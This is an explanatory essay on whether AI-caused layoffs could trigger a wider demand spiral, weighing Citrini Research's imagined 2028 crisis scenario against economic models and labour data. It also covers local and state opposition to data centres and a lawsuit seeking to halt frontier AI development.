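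## Could layoffs caused by AI lead to further layoffs?

In a displacement spiral, workers laid off because of AI spend less, and the lost sales lead to more layoffs. This can happen even if AI never helps to improve itself.

### Citrini Research's scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* is the memo at the centre of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026. The memo is written as if in June 2028, with American unemployment at 10.2% and share prices down 38% from their October 2026 peak. These figures are imagined, and Citrini Research was certain that some of the story would not come true.

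In this scenario, the trouble starts in software, where coding agents become so good that large companies can threaten to build their own programs instead of renting them. One supplier has to offer a 30% discount. ServiceNow, a real company that charges for its software by the user, also loses revenue when its customers lay people off, because a customer with 15% fewer staff cancels 15% of its licences. ServiceNow then cuts 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI, so the companies that AI threatens most adopt it fastest.

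Firms normally invest less when their sales fall. In the scenario, they keep buying AI because it costs less than the staff it replaces. For example, a company might cut its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raise its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget would quadruple, but its total costs would fall by $15 million.

Many displaced workers end up in worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber for $45,000, and others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are next. The top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, but by the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession.

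Debt then makes things worse. Private-credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. The funds could normally wait out such losses, because their investors cannot withdraw money quickly. But some of the money comes from life insurers, and regulators start to require insurers to hold more capital against these loans. The insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and a crash follows in November.

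The last link in Citrini Research's scenario is the $13 trillion mortgage market. Lenders approved mortgages for people with good credit records and high salaries, but many of those borrowers no longer earn those salaries. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. Missed payments are still well below their 2008 level, but Citrini Research fears that a mortgage crisis would cut lending and spending further.

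On the first trading day after the essay appeared, the Dow Jones share index fell 821 points, IBM nearly 13% and DoorDash 6.6%, according to Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The falls are weak evidence for the scenario, because the essay contained no new facts. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, suspects that traders panicked together and sold shares in the companies the essay named. IBM had a separate reason to fall, because Anthropic had just announced that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, points to new tariffs as another reason investors were nervous. Futures prices pointed to a modest recovery by the next morning, according to Quartz's *Doomsday Substack post rattles markets*.

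### Why firms would not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might keep laying off workers even if they lose customers as a result. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread over every firm in the industry.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same job for $30, a saving of $70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so each job lost costs the industry $35 in sales. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, and the cost of fitting AI into them rises steadily from nothing for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. These are the paper's illustrative proportions, in dollars:

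| Firms in the industry | Lost sales that a firm bears per job it cuts | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% | $6.10 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | $4.60 |
| 7 | $5 | 65% | $1.60 |
| Very many | Almost nothing | 70% | Nothing |

When there are very many firms, each automates twice as many jobs as would be best for the firms as a group, and lost sales and integration costs use up the entire saving. A promise to automate fewer jobs would not help, because each firm does better by breaking it. A tax on each automated job, equal to the sales other firms lose because of it, would help. With seven firms, that tax would be $30 per job.

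So foresight alone does little to restrain automation. But the model covers a single period and leaves out the feedback that would create a spiral. A firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so losing sales doesn't lead it to automate more. In a version where layoffs push wages down, automation saves less money and firms do less of it, though only because workers earn less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability in the economy and do not claim that a crisis is under way.

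### The arithmetic of the spiral

In another invented example, AI cuts wages by 100, and workers spend 80 less. The firms' owners spend or invest 50 of what they gain, so total demand falls by 30. If firms cut wages by another 0.5 for each unit of lost demand, wages fall by a further 15. The loop's gain is then 15/100, or 0.15, and the total loss of wages is 100/(1 − 0.15), or about 118.

gain = (fall in workers' spending − rise in owners' spending) × wages lost per unit of lost demand

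Both spending figures here are per unit of lost wages. The table gives them per 100.

| Case | Fall in workers' spending | Rise in owners' spending | Wages lost per unit of lost demand | Gain | Total wage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners spend nearly all they gain | 80 | 90 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 95 |
| First example | 80 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 118 |
| Owners save most of it | 80 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 154 |
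| Firms also cut jobs harder | 80 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 333 |
| Debt and fear also cut spending | 130 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.20 | no limit |

In the first example, firms would have to cut more than $3.30 of wages for every dollar of lost sales before the spiral ran away. A runaway spiral is much easier to reach if several things go wrong together. Spending can fall by more than the lost wages if lenders cut off laid-off workers or people who still have jobs start saving out of fear.

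The first example assumes that every later layoff also replaces a worker with AI and saves owners money. If firms instead cut those jobs because sales have fallen, owners gain nothing from those layoffs. Each further 100 of lost wages cuts demand by 80, and the total loss is 125 instead of 118.

A gain well below one can still do a lot of harm. With a gain of 0.35, a recession that began for some other reason and would have cut wages by 4% would instead cut them by about 6%.

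### Lower prices

Krugman is quite sure the scenario gets the economics wrong, because it counts the lower spending of people who lose from AI but leaves out the higher spending of people who gain. If AI makes services cheaper, their buyers have more to spend on other things, as in some of the scenario's own examples. In one, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from at least 2.5% to under 1%, so the buyer and seller of a $500,000 house keep at least $7,500 that used to go to the agent. The economist Brian Albrecht makes a similar complaint in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, arguing that damping is the normal case and that anyone who predicts a spiral needs a specific reason why damping would fail.

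Krugman's one exception is that AI could cause a recession if the people and firms it hurt were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but the mortgage part of the scenario describes something close to it. Mortgage payments of $40,000 a year take up 22% of a $180,000 income but 89% of a $45,000 income, and cheaper software doesn't reduce them. The effect on the economy depends on how many families are in this position, and Citrini Research gives no estimate.

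The price brake also fails if firms face little competition and keep the savings from AI as profit instead of lowering prices. If prices for services that AI now performs stayed flat while profit margins widened, that would suggest the brake is weak. Rising mortgage arrears among former high earners would suggest the same.

### Profits that owners spend or invest

Two days after the essay appeared, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight argues that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but still spend some of it. Firms can also invest their profits, and governments can tax them. If output rises, then consumers, investing firms, governments or foreigners must be buying it.

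This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", Citrini Research's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. It is a weaker objection to the scenario's recession, because output falls during it, and output and spending are equal by definition even when both are low.

The brake also operates in Citrini Research's own example, where the company that saves $30 million on staff spends $15 million of it on AI. Half of the lost wages immediately become income for AI suppliers, who spend part of it on data centres.

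Layoffs caused by AI can lead to further layoffs when owners save most of their gains and nobody borrows the savings to invest. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, warns that consumption could be weaker than productivity figures would imply if the workers who gain from AI save more of their earnings. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Imas, imagines an economy that produces only fish and coconuts, where the owners are rich and already eat as much as they want. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to coconuts, fish gets cheaper and the workers may be better off. But if machines then took over coconuts too, the workers would have no wages to buy food and the owners wouldn't want any more of it.

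Real owners can buy more than fish and coconuts. In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that very rapid progress would create such attractive new products that people would spend heavily on them. That seems plausible for people with money, but people who have lost their income couldn't do so. In the simplest version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, with the numbers above, owners would have to spend half their savings on the industry's own products to keep its sales from falling. This brake would have failed if profits rose for a year or more while consumer spending and investment both fell.

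### New kinds of work

For two centuries, people who lost jobs to machines, or their children, eventually found other work. Citrini Research accepts this and cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. But it argues that AI is different because AI also gets better at the jobs that displaced workers would move into. In its scenario, AI creates new jobs, but each one replaces dozens of old ones and pays much less.

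Flight answers with John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would work fifteen hours a week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity rose about as much as Keynes expected, but people chose to consume more instead of working much less. This is good evidence that people will want new things, but weaker evidence that people will make them, because no machine in Keynes's century could do most office work. Flight also argues that many jobs involve physical work, personal relationships or legal responsibility, and are expensive to automate. This argument is stronger for the next few years. Even in the scenario, openings in construction, health care and the trades hold up fairly well.

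New work can also arrive too late or pay too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, which economists call the Engels' pause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this period as a reason to take the scenario more seriously. But wages lagged for decades without a collapse in demand, so the Engels' pause is better evidence for a long squeeze on workers than for a spiral.

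In the model, the over-automation problem disappears if displaced workers recover all of their former income, and reverses if they earn more than before. The most useful evidence would therefore be displaced workers' pay a year or two after they lost their jobs. If most of them earned far less, and AI was already taking over the jobs they had moved to, their new jobs would do little to slow further layoffs.

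### Slow adoption and the cost of compute

Flight also argues that AI that improves itself would not necessarily spread through the economy as fast as it improves, because companies have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In early 2026 the share of American adults who used AI at work every day was fairly stable, which Flight takes as a sign that mass displacement was not imminent.

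The faster AI eliminates jobs, the more people are out of work at once. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million jobs and each displaced worker takes a year to find another. About 1 million of these people would be out of work at any time if the losses were spread over ten years, compared with about 5 million if they were spread over two. But slow adoption only gives the other brakes time to work. Daly also points out in *The Convergence Problem* that slow adoption overall can hide a rapid collapse in a few industries, which is how Citrini Research's crisis begins.

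A shortage of compute could also slow layoffs. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more compute than companies use now. Flight argues that if demand pushed the cost of AI above the cost of a worker for some tasks, firms would keep the worker. This is correct in principle, but AI may start out far cheaper than the worker. In the scenario, an AI agent that costs $200 a month does the work of the product manager, who earned $180,000 a year. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match her salary. An agent that could do her whole job might cost much more. If it cost $60,000 a year, its price would only have to triple.

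A rise in the cost of AI relative to wages should slow layoffs most for tasks where AI is only slightly cheaper than people. This effect will weaken if the cost of a given level of AI ability keeps falling about 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. If the price of AI labour rose sharply and firms still replaced workers at the same rate, the effect would be very weak.

### Interest-rate cuts

When people spend too little, a central bank usually cuts interest rates to make borrowing cheaper and saving less attractive. Citrini Research argues that this could ease the financial crisis without fixing its cause, since cheap loans would not make human work scarce again. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) use an explicit model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* and reach a more hopeful conclusion.

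In one model, workers spend everything they earn and owners save a good part of their income. AI lets machines do more tasks, which raises the owners' share of national income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, weak demand causes actual output to fall by about 7% and stay there. If it sets rates to maintain full employment, output rises instead, and workers eventually consume more than they did before AI.

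Fornaro and Wolf's model is also a strong reply to Flight, who thinks demand would suffer a lasting fall only if AI replaced nearly all labour. In the model, a shift of three percentage points in income is enough, but only because the central bank fails to act. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, and they chose their numbers for illustration. Output in their slump also settles at a lower level instead of falling indefinitely.

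They identify two situations in which rate cuts fail. At first, AI lowers the number of workers that firms want at current wages. Keeping everyone employed then requires wages to fall relative to prices, which happens through inflation because employers rarely cut pay. A central bank worried about inflation may not cut rates enough. Later, workers' spending may be so weak that full employment would require an interest rate below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. Lenzu adds that AI may change the normal level of interest rates and how prices respond to the economy, so a central bank could easily misjudge what is needed.

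Smith complains that Citrini Research used no explicit model, so nobody can check its assumptions. Smith sees two vaguely plausible ways for an AI boom to crash the economy, one of which is a financial crisis caused by failing businesses, but thinks neither is very likely. If a crash did happen, Smith writes, "we know how to deal with it". Fornaro and Wolf have since built a model in which a slump can happen, but it partly supports Smith, because the usual remedy of cutting interest rates works unless inflation prevents the cuts or rates reach their lower limit of zero.

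The economist Mike Konczal also used explicit models. According to Daly, he used DSGE models to formalise the criticisms about how AI's gains are distributed. In these standard models, households, firms and the central bank respond to one another over time.

Rate cuts would appear to do little to slow layoffs if unemployment kept rising after the central bank had lowered rates close to zero. High inflation alongside rising unemployment would be an earlier warning that rate cuts might not help much.

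### Benefits and government spending

Unemployment benefits start when workers lose their jobs, without a new law. In the first example, workers lost 100 in wages and cut their spending by 80. If benefits replaced 40 of the lost wages, workers would cut their spending by only 48. Owners would still spend 50 more, so demand would rise slightly and the loop would stop at once.

American benefits would do much less than this for the people in the scenario. They usually run out after about six months, and they are capped, so they replace a much smaller share of a $180,000 salary than of a $40,000 one. Citrini Research also points out that the government relies on taxing wages. In the scenario, federal revenue falls 12% below projections just as more people need help. The federal government can borrow to cover the gap, but most states have to balance their budgets, so they may respond to falling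 tax revenue by laying off workers such as teachers, which would make the spiral stronger.

New laws could do more. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which support workers' incomes and restrain inflation by making workers cheaper to employ. A universal basic income, the same payment to everyone, would also raise spending. But in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it would not make firms automate any less, because they would still save as much by replacing each worker.

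Flight predicts that democracies will step in before the worst happens. The American response to the pandemic supports this, since Congress approved enormous spending within weeks. But the pandemic was an obvious cause, and most people expected it to pass. Layoffs from AI could build over several years while politicians argued about what was causing them, as they do in the scenario. If each round of the spiral takes a quarter and its gain is 0.35, about 96% of the extra wage losses from a wave of layoffs occur within three quarters. A law that took a year to pass could still speed up the recovery, but it would come too late to prevent most of those losses.

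## Do employment and spending figures show such a spiral?

By late 2026, fewer young Americans were working in some of the jobs that AI can do, but total employment and consumer spending were still growing. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* argues that AI's effects on jobs should become visible earlier in the United States than in other large economies, and describes the effect on total employment so far as muted.

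### A 19% gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group where a language model could do the most work.

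Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

This doesn't mean that 19% of young people's jobs disappeared. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, the figures work out roughly as follows:

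| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In more exposed jobs | 57 | 51 |
| In less exposed jobs | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two thirds of the decline. The same 19% gap would have appeared with no fall in total employment if about five of the 100 workers had moved from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so if its exposed jobs had grown as fast as its less exposed ones, total employment at these firms would be at most about 1.2% higher.

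The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. The spiral in Citrini Research's scenario depends on established, well-paid employees losing the salaries that pay their mortgages, but employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Graduates who can't find work will also spend less than those with jobs, but they have no salary to lose and usually no mortgage.

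Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and unexposed jobs either, though these figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California, which is closer to the scenario.

### How much of the gap AI explains

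Some of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results are hard to explain without AI, though they do not claim that it caused the whole gap. They used data on requests to Anthropic's Claude that distinguish handing over a task from asking for help with one. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand over tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly ask for help. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed group.

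Education is the strongest rival explanation. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the group most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

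Exposed jobs boomed compared with other jobs during the pandemic in 2020. Their relative position has since fallen by about 30 points, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in a national survey by the US Census Bureau, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. The main payroll sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it misses jobs at start-ups. The payroll study is therefore good evidence that young people have found it harder to enter office work, but weak evidence about how many jobs the country has lost.

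### France and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reached a similar result for France in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026. They combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a language model rated how much of the work in each occupation AI could do, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work required. Translators and journalists were among the most exposed.

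Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). However, departures from permanent jobs in the same age group also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

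If each set of occupations had begun with 100 hires and 100 departures a year, the most exposed would now have about 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of five jobs a year. The least exposed would have about 92 hires and 94 departures, a net loss of one or two. The two sets therefore differ by about 20 hires a year but only about four jobs. The fall in departures may have caused part of the fall in hiring, since an employee who stays leaves no vacancy. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

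A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in Canada's youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Earlier in the year, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment had generally increased up to December 2025, both in jobs exposed to AI and in those that were not.

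In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while job losses and resignations were about as common there as elsewhere. Its comparison begins in 2019, before ChatGPT's release, so AI can explain only part of this.

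Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. Nine in ten executives said the same in the survey mentioned earlier. These answers could miss some job losses, because a firm that loses customers to an automated rival may cut staff and still truthfully report that its own use of AI had no effect on employment.

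### American output, spending and pay

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Axios reported in November that consumer spending and AI investment had both contributed to an upward revision of this figure. Somebody bought the extra output, so there was no general collapse in demand that quarter. The growth figure doesn't distinguish between buyers, though, so data-centre construction could hide a fall in household spending.

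Total consumer spending is a more direct measure, but it can hide cuts by most households. If the top tenth of earners do more than half of the spending, as Citrini Research writes, a 5% rise in their spending would cancel out a 5% fall in everyone else's.

Unemployment figures would show mass layoffs fairly quickly, but they are a poor guide to a slowdown in hiring. Official statistics generally count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one, so they exclude graduates who give up looking and return to university, as well as those who take part-time jobs in bars.

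Output per hour worked was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. If firms had replaced 5% of all working hours with AI without losing output, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 5%. Replacement on that scale has probably not happened yet, although AI could account for part of the 2.1%.

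The share of national income that goes to employees comes closest to matching the scenario. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year that share is below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). A fall from 50% to 47% would match the shift that can cause a slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

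Employees' share of national income can fall while their total pay rises. If national income grows by 5% in a year, a share that starts at 50% has to drop below 47.6% before total pay falls. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profits in other industries. Self-employed income is left out of the share, so if the product manager in Citrini Research's scenario drove for Uber as an independent contractor, her new income would not count towards it.

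A modest spiral would not show up in any of these figures. Suppose AI caused the whole shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, and that this lowered total wages by 1.2%. At a gain of 0.35, the spiral would have lowered wages by about another 0.6% over three and a half years, or less than 0.2% a year. Steady spending is good evidence that no large spiral is under way, but weak evidence that the brakes would be strong enough if AI displaced many more people.

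### Do firms that lose sales automate faster?

The spiral depends most on firms responding to falling sales by adopting more AI. If they don't, lost sales could still lead to ordinary layoffs but would not speed up automation.

The limited evidence points mildly against such a spiral. In a euro-area survey analysed by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, while construction and trade showed no clear pattern. If struggling firms were the most likely to adopt AI, heavy users would more often expect to cut jobs. But successful firms can more easily afford AI, and their answers could hide a smaller number of struggling firms that adopt it out of desperation.

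The scenario begins in the computer programming industry. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, finds that employment there has started to fall over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry adds has kept rising. This is consistent with AI replacing workers, but because business is good, it is not evidence that falling sales drive automation.

A better test would use firms that lost sales for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a new tariff in their main export market. If they then increased their spending on AI by 15%, while similar firms that kept their customers increased theirs by 5%, that would suggest that losing sales leads firms to spend more on AI. If both groups increased it equally, or the firms that lost sales cut back, the spiral would lack the step that is supposed to distinguish it from an ordinary recession. The ADP records can't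 be used for this test because Brynjolfsson and colleagues receive them without the firms' identities, so they can't match employment to each firm's use of AI.

### The pattern that would indicate a spiral

In an ordinary recession, pay and consumption fall, and firms tend to cut investment too. If AI makes most people richer, productivity and consumption rise together. In a displacement spiral, productivity would rise while total pay and consumption fell, and the usual remedies for a recession would not help.

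| Sign that the brakes are failing | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour rises unusually fast | Absent: up 2.1% in a year |
| Total pay falls | Probably absent: employees' share fell, but national income grew |
| Consumer spending falls | Absent: it contributed to the upward revision of growth |
| Few new jobs appear in less exposed work | Absent: young people's employment there is up about 10% since November 2022 |
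| Firms that lose sales adopt AI faster | Unknown: surveys point mildly the other way |
| Rate cuts bring no recovery | Untested: there has been no slump to recover from |

The employment gap for young workers kept widening while American interest rates stabilised and then fell. This is weak evidence that lower rates may not bring back young workers' jobs, but a central bank aims to support total employment, which continued to grow.

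In a survey of French firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 31% of those using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, the surveyed firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but they do not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the firms are right, lower prices would do little to slow a spiral. But these are only forecasts, and competition may force prices down even if firms do not plan to cut them.

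Employment and spending figures would show a spiral late. The American payroll study came out about two months after the last data it used, and the French study about seven months after. The revised estimate of American output for July to September appeared on 25 November. If layoffs surged in January 2027 and savings supported spending for two or three quarters, as in Citrini Research's scenario, the revised accounts would probably first show the fall between November 2027 and early 2028. Savings that postpone a fall in spending also slow the spiral, which makes the delay less dangerous.

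Employment data would give an earlier warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly indicators that could show within a few months whether the decline had spread from young recruits to the experienced, highly paid workers the scenario depends on.

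## Do governments, courts and public opposition slow AI or speed it up?

Most of the ways institutions can slow a feedback loop require somebody to object, though unemployment benefits start automatically. People notice or fear a harm, someone with power takes up the complaint, and a rule, a refusal or an extra cost follows. How much this slows the loop depends on how long the process takes, how much of the activity it covers, and whether the activity can move elsewhere. A town can refuse a data centre within weeks, but the developer can try the next county. A national law would be harder to escape but could take years to pass.

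### Opposition to data centres

American opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, counts data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) gives its total for 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the second. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) covers the third quarter, but uses figures for cancellations only, from a different tracker, Relae. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study from the consultancy Carbon Direct, includes only AI projects that failed or stalled mainly because of local opposition.

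| Period | What the tracker counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| January 2024–May 2026 | AI projects cancelled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |

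These rows overlap and use different definitions, so adding them up would be a mistake, but cancellations have clearly risen. Relae counted seven in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Of those 16, local governments formally denied seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

In May, Fortune reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's expected six large American companies to make $785 billion of capital investments in 2026, or about $196 billion a quarter. The $64 billion of projects cancelled in the third quarter is about a third of that quarterly figure. If developers lost that much every quarter and moved none of the projects elsewhere, the eventual loss could be very large. But this is close to a worst case, because developers announce far more than they build. The figures in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned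 Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) imply a planned American pipeline of about 387 gigawatts, more than three times the average power that all the world's data centres would use in 2030 under the IEA's projection. Many of these projects would probably have failed even without opposition.

Spending has also kept rising. Moody's raised its forecast in May, after the quarter in which Data Center Watch recorded the most disruption. It expected the six companies to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

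### From town votes to state pauses

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose restrictions in 40 of them, according to unofficial results in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). The exception was in North Dakota, according to *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026). Some of these votes were not binding. Of the 50 local measures that Montminy lists for the whole year, 24 were bans or temporary pauses and ten were only advisory.

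State governments cover more ground, and some have acted quickly. On 14 July New York's governor signed the first statewide moratorium, which halts new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, as Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) explains. It lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the affected projects at $10 billion, little more than 1% of the spending Moody's expects for the year.

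Texas matters much more, with 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity. Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals and state permits in August and expanded the pause in September. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium until the state passes new protections. Thomas counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the American total.

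Most of the candidates promised pauses that would end once new rules were ready. Their pledges also concern new construction, so they are less likely to affect the 56.7 gigawatts already being built across the country. Even a strict pause might therefore have little effect on the supply of compute until those sites were finished.

The new rules could matter more than the pauses. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants data centres to pay all their utility costs, employ union labour and supply their own energy. Higher utility bills would barely slow developers, but supplying their own energy could delay them for years while they wait for gas turbines. On-site gas plants also need air permits, which often come from offices the governor controls. Thomas expects some new governors to delay or block these permits.

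### Where refused projects go

Nobody seems to have counted how many data centre projects moved elsewhere after being refused. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes one that did. In May the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June a federal agency approved the project on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. The same agency is considering at least 35 applications related to data centres in six western states.

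Some states have made it harder for local communities to refuse data centres. West Virginia exempts certain large data centres from county and municipal rules, including zoning and noise rules. Louisiana changed its zoning rules and offered a tax exemption to attract a Meta site that will cost more than $50 billion, in a parish where nearly a quarter of residents are poor. Gutierrez found that the communities that had stopped projects were close to the national average in income and race, and that very few of them were poorer communities with more non-white residents. Opposition may therefore affect where companies build more than how much they build.

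The table shows how far refusals would set back a company that builds only in the United States. It assumes that the capacity the company adds would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's newer estimate for the world.

| Share of new building that rules cover | Share of that which moves elsewhere | Building lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | 1.4 months |
| 41% | Half | 20.5% | 3 months |
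| 41% | None | 41% | 7 months |
| 80% | None | 80% | 21 months |

In every row, building continues to grow 2.5-fold a year from a lower starting point. To reduce the growth rate, opposition would have to block a larger share each year. That is possible, since more data centres give more people a reason to object, but the evidence that opposition is still spreading is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 to 833 in the first quarter. It barely grew in the second, reaching 843 by TechSpot's figures, but the November elections then extended the possible pauses to much larger areas.

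A national moratorium would stop developers from avoiding one state's moratorium by building in another. Some leading House Democrats urged a national one in November, according to McLaren's page. Their party won control of both chambers of Congress, but only 16% of the congressional winners support a ban or moratorium at any level of government, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Another 62% support regulation or conditions.

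### Courts, regulators and the White House

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

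If the nonprofits won, the order could restrain five of the most important American developers at once. A judge could also grant a temporary order before trial, so the suit could take effect unusually quickly. But a court would have to accept that a law about business practices can stop a whole line of research, and persuading it would be hard. So far the suit has stopped nothing, and even a complete victory would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue.

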